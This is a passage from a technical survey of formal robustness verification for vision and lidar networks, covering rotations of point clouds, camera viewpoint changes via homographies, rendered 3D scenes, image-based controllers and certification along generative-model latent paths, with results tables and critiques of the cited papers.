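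Neither method combines rotation with sensor noise, though both can certify small independent movements of the points as a separate property. On 64-point clouds with movements of up to 0.01 in each coordinate, about 1% of the object's size, 3DCertify certified no objects for an ordinarily trained PointNet. Certified training raised the certification rate to 91.4% but lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 77.6%.

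Missing points require a different kind of certificate, such as *PointCert* (2023), which gives deterministic guarantees against an attacker who adds, deletes or modifies a limited number of points. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) assumes a limit on the total distance that points move, and certifies a majority vote over parts of the cloud selected by frequency. Neither limit describes a rotation well, because a rotation moves nearly every point, often far.

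Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, came closer to real driving by placing a car in front of a simulated vehicle and turning it by up to 30° either way. They smoothed several car detectors and tried to certify two properties: that the detector's confidence stays at 0.8 or more, and that the volume shared by its predicted box and the true box is at least half their combined volume. For turns of up to 20°, SECOND, a lidar-only detector, passed the box test in all 62 scenes but the confidence test in none. For turns of up to 30°, CLOCs, which combines lidar with a camera, passed the confidence test in 50% of scenes and the box test in 53%.

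These certificates assume, without proof, that no two scans within a very small range of angles differ by more than the scans at the two ends of that range. The researchers checked this on random samples, but they show results only for camera images. Lidar points could violate this assumption, because a beam that moves off the edge of the car suddenly hits something metres behind it.

Other recent lidar research tests networks without proving anything about them. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026) provides a common set of attacks that move, remove or add points. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trains detectors on scans altered to imitate extreme weather.

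## Camera motion: verifying changes of viewpoint on flat scenes

Rotating an image imitates a camera that tilts sideways, but most camera movements change the picture in ways that rotation, scaling and shearing cannot reproduce. If a camera turns to face a wall at an angle, the far end of the wall shrinks in the image and the near end grows. In work presented at the computer vision conference CVPR 2026, Durand and colleagues extended piecewise-linear pixel bounds to these changes of viewpoint. The transformation parameters are three camera angles (roll tilts the camera sideways, pitch points it up or down, and yaw turns it left or right) and three distances.

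### Two views of the same plane

In an ideal camera with a focal length of f pixels, a point X to the right of the camera, Y below it and Z in front of it appears fX/Z pixels to the right of the image centre and fY/Z pixels below it. When such a camera takes two pictures of the same plane, a homography maps each point's position (u, v) in one picture to its position in the other. It multiplies (u, v, 1) by a 3 × 3 matrix H and divides the first two of the resulting numbers by the third.

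For rotation, scaling, shearing and shifts, the third number is always 1, so the division changes nothing and parallel lines stay parallel. In a general homography, the third number varies across the image with depth. Straight lines stay straight, but parallel ones can converge, as the edges of a runway do in a pilot's view.

The matrix is

H = K(R − t nᵀ/d)K⁻¹.

Here K converts directions into pixel positions, R and t describe how the camera turned and moved, n is the direction the plane faces, and d is the plane's distance from the first camera. If the camera only turns, t is zero and n and d drop out of the formula, so the mapping for roll, pitch and yaw holds for any scene, flat or not. When the camera moves, Durand and colleagues have to assume that everything in the picture lies in one plane and that nothing comes in front of it as the viewpoint changes. They also assume that software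 has already removed the lens distortion.

### Following one pixel through a turn

Take an output pixel that lies a pixels to the right of the image centre and b pixels below it. After the camera turns right by a yaw angle ψ, the pixel's content comes from this position in the original, again measured from the centre:

- horizontally, f · (f sin ψ + a cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − a sin ψ)
- vertically, f · b / (f cos ψ − a sin ψ)

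The horizontal formula equals f · tan(α + ψ), where α is the horizontal angle between the pixel's line of sight and the direction the camera points. Turning the camera adds ψ to that angle.

With a focal length of 40 pixels and a camera turn of 5°, the pixel 10 to the right of the centre and 10 below it takes its content from 13.8 to the right and 10.3 below. The pixel 10 to the left and 10 below takes its content from 6.4 to the left and 9.8 below. The picture is slightly squeezed on the right and stretched on the left, so horizontal lines above and below the centre converge towards the right.

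The formulas fail when α + ψ reaches 90°. The pixel's line of sight is then parallel to the original image plane, so the denominator is zero and the source position is infinitely far away. For the pixel on the right, this happens at a turn of 76°. Durand and colleagues found critical angles between 72° and 90° in their experiments, well outside the ranges they verified.

Away from the critical angle, the source moves smoothly and its speed has a limit. The horizontal speed is f / cos²(α + ψ) pixels per radian, which is highest at one end of the range. The paper also checks the angle at which α + ψ is zero, where the speed is lowest. This check is unnecessary, but it cannot make the limit too small. The vertical speed is also highest at one end. Over turns from 0° to 5°, the limits for the pixel on the right are 44.8 pixels per radian horizontally and 3.5 vertically. Neighbouring pixels differ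 in value by at most 1, so the pixel's value changes by at most 48.3 per radian, or about 0.84 per degree.

The rest of the method is the same as Batten and colleagues'. It fits lines to samples, then shifts them, using a Lipschitz constant to prove that the shift is large enough.

### Speed on plain rotations

Durand and colleagues compared their version with their own reimplementation of the earlier piecewise-linear program. The earlier program cannot handle perspective, so they used ordinary image rotations. The table gives the time needed to compute the bounds on a laptop, in seconds per image.

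| Images and rotation | Earlier algorithm | New version | New version, fixed number of search steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5° | 87.6 | 7.0 | 12.9 |
| MNIST, 20° | 90.3 | 36.2 | 24.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 5° | 910.3 | 98.7 | 148.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 20° | 891.0 | 530.9 | 415.2 |

Much of the speedup comes from processing pixels in parallel on a 20-thread processor, and the last column isolates this effect. For small rotations, the new version also needs far fewer search steps, 17.5 instead of 124 on MNIST. At 20°, its search wastes time splitting pieces that do not converge, so using a fixed number of steps is faster. The bounds are only slightly tighter.

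### The competition networks

Durand and colleagues then tested networks from the verification competition on 100 images per dataset, using black padding and the VENUS solver. The table gives the percentage certified, with the number of timeouts in brackets. The two MNIST networks are the smallest and largest of three.

| Camera motion | Effect on the image | MNIST, 256×2 | MNIST, 256×6 | CIFAR-10, base | CIFAR-10, wide | Traffic signs |
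|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0–5° | rotation | 61 | 48 | 69 | 73 (11) | 0 |
| Pitch, 0–5° | perspective | 5 | 2 | 10 (1) | 5 (47) | 0 |
| Yaw, 0–5° | perspective | 25 | 7 (3) | 7 (1) | 6 (50) | 0 |
| Forward, 0–1 m | perspective | 50 | 40 | 21 | 19 (33) | 0 |
| Sideways, 0–1 m | shearing | 73 | 62 | 83 | 85 (3) | 0 |
| Vertical, 0–1 m | vertical scaling | 53 | 42 | 24 | 33 (28) | 0 |

For traffic signs, 178 of the 600 attempts timed out, and the solver took about an hour and a half on average. On the smaller MNIST network, the certified rate for yaw fell as the range grew: 76% for turns of up to 1°, 68% for 2°, 57% for 3°, 41% for 4°, 25% for 5° and 0% for 10°.

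Durand and colleagues conclude that the networks have systematic weaknesses to changes of viewpoint. They suggest that the networks did better on roll and sideways movement because these produce ordinary rotations and shears, which resemble pixel noise more closely and are common in training data. But vertical movement also produces an ordinary transformation, scaling, and the base CIFAR-10 network's rate for it was 24%, close to the rate for forward movement.

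The distance the pixels move is a simpler explanation for the three angles. The critical angles in the paper imply a focal length of roughly 40 pixels or more for MNIST, whose images are 28 pixels wide. Turning the camera by 5° then shifts the whole digit by at least 3.5 pixels, and turning it by 10° shifts the digit by about 7 pixels, a quarter of the image's width. Rolling the camera by 5° moves a pixel that is 10 pixels from the centre by only 0.9 pixels.

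The distances are harder to interpret. The paper's formulas assume the plane is the ground beneath a level camera, which suits a runway or road markings. A traffic sign stands upright, and if it faces the camera, a sideways step shifts its image without shearing it. The sideways test on traffic signs therefore covers a distortion that a camera passing a sign would not produce. For digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, a distance in metres has no physical meaning, because the size of the effect depends on the assumed camera height.

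### Which failures are real

None of these figures shows that a network fails on a real change of viewpoint. Durand and colleagues do not report taking an image without a certificate, transforming it by a specific angle or distance, and finding that the network mislabelled the result. As in the tests by Batten and colleagues, a counterexample from VENUS may be an image that no camera position produces. A timeout is even weaker evidence of failure, and half the images in the yaw test on the wide CIFAR-10 network timed out.

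The verification competition is stricter about this. Under the 2026 rules, which Ladner and colleagues describe, the organisers run the network on every submitted counterexample and require the input to satisfy the original specification exactly. Earlier editions allowed a small tolerance, which the organisers removed for inputs because enlarging the permitted set can turn a property that holds into one that fails. A pixel relaxation also enlarges the permitted set.

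Still, many of the MNIST failures are probably real. Random shifts of up to 2 pixels made one of Balunović and colleagues' PGD-trained MNIST networks misclassify nearly half the images, and a turn of 5° moves the digit further than that. Input splitting could help separate real failures from loose bounds. Durand and colleagues call it the usual remedy for wide ranges but report no results with it.

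The 0% for traffic signs is much weaker evidence. The network comes from *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (Postovan and Erașcu, 2023) and labels 81.5% of test images correctly. It is binarized, meaning that its weights and most of its neuron outputs are either −1 or 1. If a neuron's input might cross zero, its output can jump between these two values, and the verifier has to allow for both. In the 2023 competition, Postovan and Erașcu posed 45 problems about pixel noise on this network and two similar ones, with noise limits from 1 to 15 brightness levels out of 255. No tool proved any of the properties. α,β-CROWN reported the most counterexamples, 39, but three penalties gave it a negative score. Marabou scored highest, with 18 counterexamples and one penalty.

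The correction step in the homography method uses a tolerance of 0.01 and, as printed, shifts every bound outward by at least that much, so even a pixel that never changes gets a lower bound 0.01 too low and an upper bound 0.01 too high. The solver must therefore also prove that the network withstands independent noise of about 2.5 brightness levels on every pixel. MNIST networks often tolerate far more, but these traffic-sign networks may be so sensitive that this noise prevents every certificate, even if the camera hardly moves. Running the test with no camera movement would show how many certificates the tolerance alone prevents.

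### Padding

When a camera turns, part of the scene that was outside the original image comes into view, so the software has to fill those pixels with made-up values. At a yaw of 5° with the focal lengths implied above, these pixels cover roughly an eighth of the image's width.

Durand and colleagues certified networks against yaw on CIFAR-10 with five padding rules. Of these, "replicate" repeats the edge pixel, "reflect" mirrors the image at its border, and "wrap" continues with pixels from the opposite side.

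| Yaw range | Black (%) | Grey (%) | Replicate (%) | Reflect (%) | Wrap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2.5° | 34 | 33 | 42 | 42 | 35 |
| 0–5° | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7 |

They attribute the differences to the stark borders that black and grey padding create, which make the images unlike those in training. Wrapping fits this explanation because it reuses real content but leaves a visible seam where opposite sides meet. Pixel values also change abruptly as a seam moves across the image. This loosens the bounds, so the lower rates don't necessarily mean that the network makes more errors. For traffic signs, reflection padding left the rate at 0%.

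Whichever rule gives the highest rate, the certificate covers pixels that the rule made up. A real camera would record whatever stands beside the original scene, such as another sign or a parked lorry. These pixels are a guess even when the camera only turns, although the rest of the mapping is then exact.

### The runway classifier

Durand and colleagues derived their formulas with vision-based landing in mind, and two of the four work at Joby Aviation. They trained a small residual network to tell whether a runway is visible, so that a pilot can decide whether to continue an approach. They took the images from LARD, a dataset of landing approaches, and reduced them to 32 × 32 pixels. They labeled an image positive if its runway was larger than 25 pixels and negative if it was smaller than 1 pixel, and left out the rest.

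The network labels about 91% of its 656 test images correctly. Its training included randomly rotated, shifted and perspective-distorted copies of images but no method designed for robustness. Durand and colleagues tested correctly classified images and certified 16% of them for camera movements of up to 10 cm and 1% for rotations of up to 1°.

The paper presents the result as evidence of practical vulnerability to camera motion. The 10 cm figure is weak support for that conclusion, because such a small movement barely changes the image from a distance. For a level camera 50 m above the ground, moving 10 cm sideways shifts the bottom row of a 32-pixel image by about 0.03 pixels and the rows above it by less. If the runway test used the same tolerance of 0.01, much of the difficulty may have come from the tolerance rather than the camera movement. The network might be sensitive to that much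 pixel noise, but the paper does not identify a camera position at which it fails to detect a runway.

The conference abstract describes this as the first formal verification of a vision-based landing system under three-dimensional perturbations. The system is a yes-or-no classifier for tiny images and does not locate the runway or guide the aircraft. Under the aviation guidance that Durand and colleagues followed in choosing a low-criticality task, much more evidence would be needed before such a component could land an aircraft.

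### Using a point cloud of the scene

Software can use a three-dimensional model of a scene to compute what the camera would see from another position, including objects that come into view or hide one another. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* for MetaRoom, a simulated 3 by 3 metre room with one of 20 objects on a table. Their model is a coloured point cloud of the whole room, with points 2.5 mm apart. To produce an image, they project every point onto the image grid and keep the one nearest the camera in each pixel.

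The classifier averages its predictions over views of the scene from random camera positions around the actual one. For movement along one axis, the smoothing formula for image rotations applies unchanged. There is no interpolation error, because every view comes directly from the point cloud, and moving the camera twice is the same as moving it once by the combined amount.

The table gives the results for a ResNet-50, trained separately for each motion, as shares of 120 test images. Each certificate uses 1,000 random camera positions and has 99% confidence.

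| Camera motion | Accuracy (%) | Correct at all 100 sampled positions (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and back, ±10 cm | 86.7 | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| Left and right, ±5 cm | 86.7 | 80.0 | 70.8 |
| Up and down, ±5 cm | 94.2 | 90.8 | 89.2 |
| Roll, ±7° | 95.0 | 91.7 | 88.3 |
| Pitch, ±2.5° | 94.2 | 91.7 | 86.7 |
| Yaw, ±2.5° | 99.2 | 98.3 | 96.7 |

The middle column provides a check that the homography tests lack. For every image this column excludes, at least one sampled position fooled the smoothed classifier, so the only undecided images are those that make up the gap between the last two columns, which ranges from 1 to 9 percentage points. These rates are far higher than those for homographies, but they are for smoothed networks trained for the motion being tested, in rooms with a complete model.

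Even after certification, a robot that uses the smoothed classifier needs views from many nearby positions for every decision, so it must either render them from a model or physically move its camera. Hu and colleagues tried smoothing on a robot arm with a camera, using only ten views per decision and computing no certificates. The share of test positions classified correctly throughout ten small movements rose by 0.1 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the axis.

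In the later *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) add the noise to the pixels instead. They render the scene from evenly spaced camera positions and certify a pixel radius around each image, much as TSS does for rotations. Each pixel in a rendered image shows a single point of the cloud, so its value stays constant until the camera moves far enough for the pixel to show another point. If the positions are close enough together, every pixel of an in-between image matches one of the two neighbouring images. The squared distances from the in-between image to its two neighbours then add up to the squared distance between the neighbours, so the nearer one is at most 1/√2 times the distance between them away. If the certified radius around each neighbour is larger than this bound, the certificate covers every position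 in between.

This approach reached about 80% certified accuracy with 30% as many projected images, although one passage in the paper could also mean 80% of the certified accuracy that motion smoothing achieved. Another version needs only the points visible from one position, which a depth camera can supply, but it assumes that points hidden from that position would not change the projected pixels much.

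Point clouds also allow deterministic certificates. Durand and colleagues describe their work as the first formal verification of projective transformations that needs no complex simulation or explicit model of image formation. The claim depends on that qualification, because *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*, a 2023 workshop abstract, had already combined a dense point cloud with linear pixel bounds and standard verifiers. It reports a speed advantage over smoothing only at small radii. The competition includes a simplified MetaRoom benchmark with interval pixel bounds, for which Ladner and colleagues give typical ranges of 0.01 mm and 0.00025°. The smoothed classifiers have certificates for movements up to 10,000 times as large. This is probably partly because rendered pixels jump from one colour to another without interpolation, so even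 a slight movement can force a pixel's interval to include both colours.

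## Controllers that act on images, and rendered 3D scenes

A certificate for a camera movement covers a range of movements chosen in advance. But when a network steers a vehicle by camera, each action changes the vehicle's position and therefore the next image. A guarantee for one image cannot rule out a collision after twenty actions that each looked reasonable. At each step, the verifier has to account for every position the vehicle could reach and the set of images visible from those positions.

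### Following the loop

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, write one step of the loop as

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(o(xₜ))).

Here xₜ is the state, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum. The function o produces the image, the controller π turns the image into an action, and the dynamics f give the next state. Starting from a set of possible states, the verifier computes a simple set that contains every possible next state, then repeats this from that set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that many steps.

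If the set of states computed at one step is too large, the set of images is too large as well, which loosens the bounds on the next action. The one-row image shows how quickly the bounds can loosen. Let the state be the position t of the white spot, between 0 and 1, so that the image is (0, 1 − t, t, 0). The controller moves the spot left by half the value of the third pixel, so the next position is t − t/2 = t/2, which lies between 0 and 0.5.

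Interval pixel bounds only tell the verifier that the third pixel is between 0 and 1. The verifier must therefore allow for a spot at 0 that moves left by 0.5 and a spot at 1 that doesn't move, so it computes a range of −0.5 to 1 for the next position. This range is 50% wider than the previous one, even though the real range has halved. Linear pixel bounds preserve the third pixel's dependence on t and give the exact range.

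### One transformation per object

DeepG transforms the whole image at once, so it does not suit a scene whose parts move differently. One such scene is Acrobot, a standard simulated control problem with two arms joined end to end. Estornell and colleagues instead give each moving object its own picture, its own transformation and a mask that records how much of each pixel the object covers. The system's state determines the transformation parameters. In Acrobot, the first arm rotates by its angle θ₁. The second rotates by θ₂ and then shifts by (r cos θ₁, r sin θ₁), the position of the first arm's end, where r is that arm's length in pixels.

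The objects are then stacked on the background. With two objects, a pixel has the value

c₀(1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) + m₁c₁(1 − m₂) + m₂c₂,

where c₀ is the background colour and mᵢ and cᵢ are the transformed mask and colour of object i. Suppose the background is white, the first arm has the value 0.2 and covers half the pixel, and the second has the value 0.6 and covers a quarter. The pixel's value is 0.375 + 0.075 + 0.15 = 0.6.

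DeepG bounds each object's mask and colour by linear functions of that object's parameters. CROWN, a form of linear bound propagation, then bounds the products in the formula. Estornell and colleagues modified CROWN to start from DeepG's bounds because running it through the rotations can take too much memory and give useless results. Propagating the image bounds through the controller and the dynamics gives a box of next states. The next step starts from that box, so the analysis loses any relationships between the state variables.

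The tests covered a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart (CartPole) and Acrobot. The controllers were fully connected six-layer networks trained by reinforcement learning. This table gives the time in seconds to bound the image, excluding the controller and the dynamics.

| Image size in pixels | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.12 | 2.48 | 2.34 |
| 25 × 25 | 0.36 | 4.83 | 4.92 |
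| 50 × 50 | 1.13 | 5.96 | 6.03 |
| 100 × 100 | 4.32 | 17.28 | 26.20 |

The boxes stayed useful for several steps, which is a short time, since a step in standard CartPole lasts a fiftieth of a second. The boxes loosened fastest for Acrobot with the largest images, though image size may not be the cause, because each size had its own controller. The paper reports no proof of a safety property, such as the pole staying upright.

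The guarantee requires known dynamics and a scene that separates cleanly into objects. It applies to images assembled by the formula above, and a simulator that redraws each arm at every angle could produce slightly different pixels along the edges. Estornell and colleagues consider the method well suited to simulation and say that real systems would need further guarantees.

### Interval images from a scene of triangles

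A flat cut-out can be rotated and shifted, but the verifier needs a three-dimensional model to show an object's other side. In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues divided space into regions within which the camera records identical images, so that one run of the network covers a whole region. VeriVis had similarly used the fact that a range of rotations produces only finitely many distinct images. In detailed scenes, however, the regions take a very long time to compute. For a model of some buildings with about 5,000 edges, the program spent more than nine hours finding 22 of the regions inside the small starting cube.

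*Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, the follow-up by Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, took three minutes on the same cube because it computes interval bounds on each pixel instead. For each triangle, the program finds a range of colours and a range of distances at every pixel. It then discards any triangle that is certainly behind another at that pixel, and the pixel's colour interval covers the colours of the remaining triangles.

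In the paper's example, a red triangle stands about 10 units from the camera and a green one about 20, against a white background. One pixel shows the red triangle from every camera position, so it is certainly red. Another shows the red triangle from only some positions and may show the green triangle or the background from the rest. The colour intervals for that pixel must contain red, green and white, so each of the three channels runs from 0 to 255 and the bounds allow any colour.

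To verify the loop, α,β-CROWN determines which directions (left, straight on or right) the controller could choose for images within the bounds. The program moves the region in each of those directions and checks for obstacles in the space the region sweeps through. If it finds a possible collision, it traces the collision back towards the start and splits the region to see whether a real path leads there. As a last resort, it returns to the exact regions, which in theory makes the method complete for the modelled scene.

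Habeeb and colleagues tested a simulated road-following drone and a warehouse robot. The program settled all 28 problems with targets up to 10.5 metres away, proving 21 safe and finding real collisions in the other 7. The exact method settled 15. A model of part of London with 68,400 edges took 82 hours, and five problems with targets 25.5 metres away were still unsolved after 20 hours. Most starting regions were apparently cubes a centimetre wide. The camera always faces the same way, so the proofs do not cover a drone that turns or tilts.

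### Bounding a photorealistic renderer

Newer scene models can be learned from photographs. A Gaussian splat scene is a large collection of fuzzy coloured blobs, each with a position, a shape and an opacity. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a neural network that gives the colour and opacity at any point in space. *Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds on the pixel values of images rendered from both kinds of scene, over a range of camera positions and angles.

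For a splat scene, the renderer projects each blob onto the image and computes its effective opacity at a pixel u:

aᵢ = oᵢ · exp(−½ (u − μᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (u − μᵢ)).

Here oᵢ is the blob's own opacity, μᵢ is its projected centre, and the 2 × 2 matrix Σᵢ describes its projected shape. The pixel's colour is the sum of aᵢcᵢ over all blobs, with each term multiplied by (1 − aⱼ) for every blob j in front of blob i. CROWN can bound most of this arithmetic, but three operations needed new methods.

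Inverting Σᵢ normally involves dividing by its determinant, and the resulting bounds are very loose when the determinant might be close to zero. Ji and colleagues instead expand the inverse as a Taylor series around a fixed matrix and bound the remainder. For ordinary numbers, this means replacing 1/(1 + d) with 1 − d + d². If |d| is at most 0.1, the error is at most 0.1³/0.9, or about 0.0011. In the paper's matrix example, the width of the bounds fell from 1.22 to 0.70, close to the 0.66 found by sampling.

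Long, thin blobs remain a problem because their matrices are nearly singular. In an example from an earlier paper also titled *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025), one matrix entry varies only from 0.316 to 0.320, but the corresponding entry of the inverse ranges from 38 to 52. Retraining the scene with a penalty on thin blobs tightened the bounds but also changed the scene that the certificate describes.

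Depth order causes a different kind of slack. The renderer sorts the blobs from front to back, and when their distances are uncertain, bounding each place in the sorted list separately allows the same blob to fill two places. For example, suppose two white blobs have effective opacities 0.8 and 0.5, and the second is always one unit behind the first, whose distance is uncertain. The pixel is always 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, but separate bounds on the sorted list give a range from 0.6 to 1.2. Ji and colleagues replace the sort with a comparison of every pair of blobs. Because the difference in distance is always one, the comparison has a definite answer and the bound is exactly 0.9.

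The remaining difficulty is that each opacity appears in many terms of the sum. If the order is fixed, the renderer can work from back to front, replacing the colour so far, C, with aᵢcᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)C at each blob. Each opacity then enters only one step. In an example with five opacities, each uncertain by 0.1, this narrowed the pixel's range from 0.780–1.029 to 0.826–0.926, and sampled values ran from 0.831 to 0.922. The method applies to points along a NeRF's ray, whose order is always fixed, but not to blobs when the camera turns, because their order can change.

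### The width of the bounds

Ji and colleagues measured the distance between each pixel's upper and lower colour bounds and averaged it over the image. The largest possible distance, from black to white, is 1.73. The last column is computed from sampled images, and any valid interval bounds must be at least that wide.

| Scene and camera range | Gaussian splats | NeRF | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
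| Lego bulldozer, yaw 5.7° | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Chair, yaw 5.7° | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Pine trees, 2 m | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Pine trees, 10 m | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Airport, roll 1.7° | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Garden, 0.5 m | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

Ji and colleagues report an over-approximation error of up to 3% in their abstract, but that fits only the best cases. In seven of the nine tests on Gaussian splats, the excess over the samples is more than 10% of the largest possible distance.

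These results rely on cutting the ranges into many pieces. Without splitting, Li, Ji and colleagues got bounds with an average width of 0.40 for an airport camera that turned by at most 0.06° either way, compared with 0.02 from sampling. They also compared the splat method with the interval images of Habeeb and colleagues on the same scenes. For a small camera shift in the London model, the splat method took 105 seconds instead of 26 minutes, and its bounds had about the same average width. For a larger shift among the pine trees, it was twice as fast, but its bounds were nearly five times as wide.

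### What the networks could prove

The main test used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and a camera that circles an object at a fixed distance and height. Ji and colleagues divided the circle into pieces and tried to prove for each piece that the network names the object correctly. The percentages are shares of these pieces.

| Object and scene model | Pieces | Correct on samples (%) | Certified (%) | Hours |
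|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane, splats | 62,832 | 96.0 | 74.5 | 19.0 |
| Car, splats | 62,832 | 96.3 | 76.7 | 14.7 |
| Truck, splats | 62,832 | 71.8 | 31.9 | 16.1 |
| Airplane, NeRF | 3,142 | 25.6 | 22.8 | 1.6 |
| Car, NeRF | 3,142 | 75.9 | 42.1 | 2.0 |

These guarantees cover at most about three quarters of the circle, although Ji and colleagues describe them as covering a full 360° sweep. Within each piece, the camera moves only about 4 millimetres for the splat airplane, which is 40 metres away, and less than 1 millimetre for the car. Adding another parameter, such as height, would multiply the 19 hours by the number of height intervals. Part of the difficulty is that the method bounds each pixel separately and loses the connections between pixels, as interval bounds did on the one-row image.

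They also certified a pose estimator on 22% to 70% of the pieces as the camera moved in a straight line, requiring its estimate to stay within 20% of the true position. For an object detector based on YOLO2, they certified 42% to 80%. The detector only had to report some box above a confidence threshold, which was as low as 0.12 in the NeRF scenes.

### When the scene model is wrong

Each of these proofs applies to the scene model, and Ji and colleagues state their assumption that the reconstruction matches reality. From their quality measurements, the typical pixel error against reference images, on a scale from 0 to 1, works out to 0.04 to 0.06 for the splat models of the airplane, car and truck, and 0.07 to 0.09 for the two NeRF scenes in the table above. These errors are larger than the noise against which researchers usually verify CIFAR-10 networks, which changes each pixel by at most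 about 0.03.

The verifier could widen every pixel interval to allow for this error, but that would require an upper bound on the error at each pixel, and the measurements give only an average. Wider intervals would also reduce the certified rates, probably by a lot. The method can already let parts of the scene vary, such as the position or opacity of the pine trees, but someone has to anticipate each variation.

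Habeeb and colleagues defend synthetic scenes by citing track tests of autonomous vehicles, in which most behaviour that was safe in simulation stayed safe on the track and most unsafe behaviour could be reproduced. This is a good reason to look for failures in simulation, but it is weaker support for a proof of safety, which is meant to exclude the rare exceptions.

In *Perception with Guarantees*, Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026) model only a target of known shape, such as a stop sign or runway markings, in black-and-white images. This smaller model is easier to check against reality, because an engineer can measure a runway marking far more easily than the appearance of an entire airport. They bound where the target's corners can appear for a range of camera poses, then work backwards from an actual image to a set of poses that must contain the true one. The guarantee depends on the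 target's measurements, the camera model and a limit on the number of wrong pixels.

Ji and colleagues leave controllers to future work, so their photorealistic scenes have not yet been used in closed-loop verification. As late as September 2026, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, called verifying image-based controllers a largely open problem. They replace the camera with a learned image generator, and their guarantee likewise applies to the real system only to the extent that the generator matches the camera.

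## GenProve: certifying along a line in a generative model's latent space

Generative models learn from example images how to add a smile or a moustache to a face, or age it by ten years. No formula describes these changes, and a three-dimensional scene model, which can show a building from a new position, has no setting for them. GenProve is a verifier that covers every image along such a change.

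### From two encodings to a row of faces

An autoencoder has an encoder network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder network that turns the list back into an approximate copy of the image. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) used lists of 32 or 64 numbers for colour photographs of faces with 12,288 pixel values each. The latent space is the set of all lists of the chosen length. The decoder accepts any of them, including lists that no photograph produced. The generator in a generative adversarial network works like the decoder, but it is trained against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones.

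Let e₁ and e₂ be the encodings of two images. The points between them are

e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁), with α from 0 to 1.

If the first image shows a head turned to one side and the second is its mirror image, decoding these points in order tends to show the head turning from one side to the other. Rotating pixels can't do this, because the first image doesn't show the far cheek or ear. The decoder fills them in from what it learned about other faces. The only transformation parameter is α.

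Mirman and colleagues paired the decoder with a network that detects 40 attributes, such as "bald" and "young". Turning a head should change none of them, so the verifier tries to prove that an attribute stays the same for every image along the segment. If the attribute changes somewhere, the verifier can instead bound the fraction of the segment on which it stays the same. Someone who trusts one of the two networks can use the result to judge the other. Otherwise, the result shows only whether the two agree.

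Ordinary verifiers do badly on such a path because, as Mohapatra and colleagues proved, a single pass with linear bounds has to certify every blend of the images as well as the images themselves. An equal blend of a head facing left and the same head facing right looks like a double exposure, and a good detector may well give a different answer on it.

### Following the segment exactly

The way around this is to keep the path as a path. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, showed how to do this exactly for networks made of piecewise-linear layers. A layer of weighted sums maps a straight segment to another straight segment, so computing its two endpoints is enough. A ReLU layer bends the segment wherever one of its inputs crosses zero. If input i is Qᵢ at the start of the segment and Rᵢ at the end, with opposite signs, the crossing is at

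α = −Qᵢ / (Rᵢ − Qᵢ).

The program cuts the segment at every crossing and maps each piece's endpoints. The next layer may cut each of these pieces again.

One example in the GenProve paper has a layer with two ReLUs, whose inputs along the segment are −1 + 3α and 4 − 6α. The first ReLU switches on at α = 1/3 and the second switches off at α = 2/3, so the layer's output has three linear pieces. We can turn this into a small classifier whose score is the sum of the two outputs minus 1.5, where a positive score means the label is right.

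| α | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The score is linear between neighbouring rows, so it is zero at α = 1/2 and α = 5/6. The classifier is wrong between these two points and right on the remaining two thirds of the segment. It labels both endpoints correctly, so checking only the endpoints would miss the failure.

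Sotoudeh and Thakur showed that sampling can fail in this way on an aircraft collision-avoidance network. They varied the distance to an approaching aircraft along a line and found a short interval where the network's output is a strong left turn, in the middle of a longer stretch where it is a weak left turn. None of the sampled points they plotted for comparison fell in the short interval.

Each ReLU can cut a segment at most once, so a network with l layers of d ReLUs produces on the order of dˡ pieces at worst. Three layers of 100 ReLUs could produce about a million pieces, which is still far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰ on/off combinations that a single layer of 100 ReLUs can have over a general input set. In practice, most ReLUs don't switch along a given line, and Sotoudeh and Thakur often needed only seconds for classifiers with more than 60,000 units.

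A decoder is harder because it has to turn a straight line into a strongly curved path of images. Mirman and colleagues observe that better generative models produce more pieces. The classifier then has to process all of them.

### Trading pieces for boxes

GenProve keeps some of the path exact and encloses the rest in boxes. The tool was originally called ApproxLine, but the published version of the paper, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021), calls it GenProve. Before each convolutional layer, the tool finds chains of more than 1,000 points and, along each chain, replaces runs of short neighbouring segments with the smallest box that contains them. It keeps long segments exact because a box around a long diagonal segment would include many points far from it.

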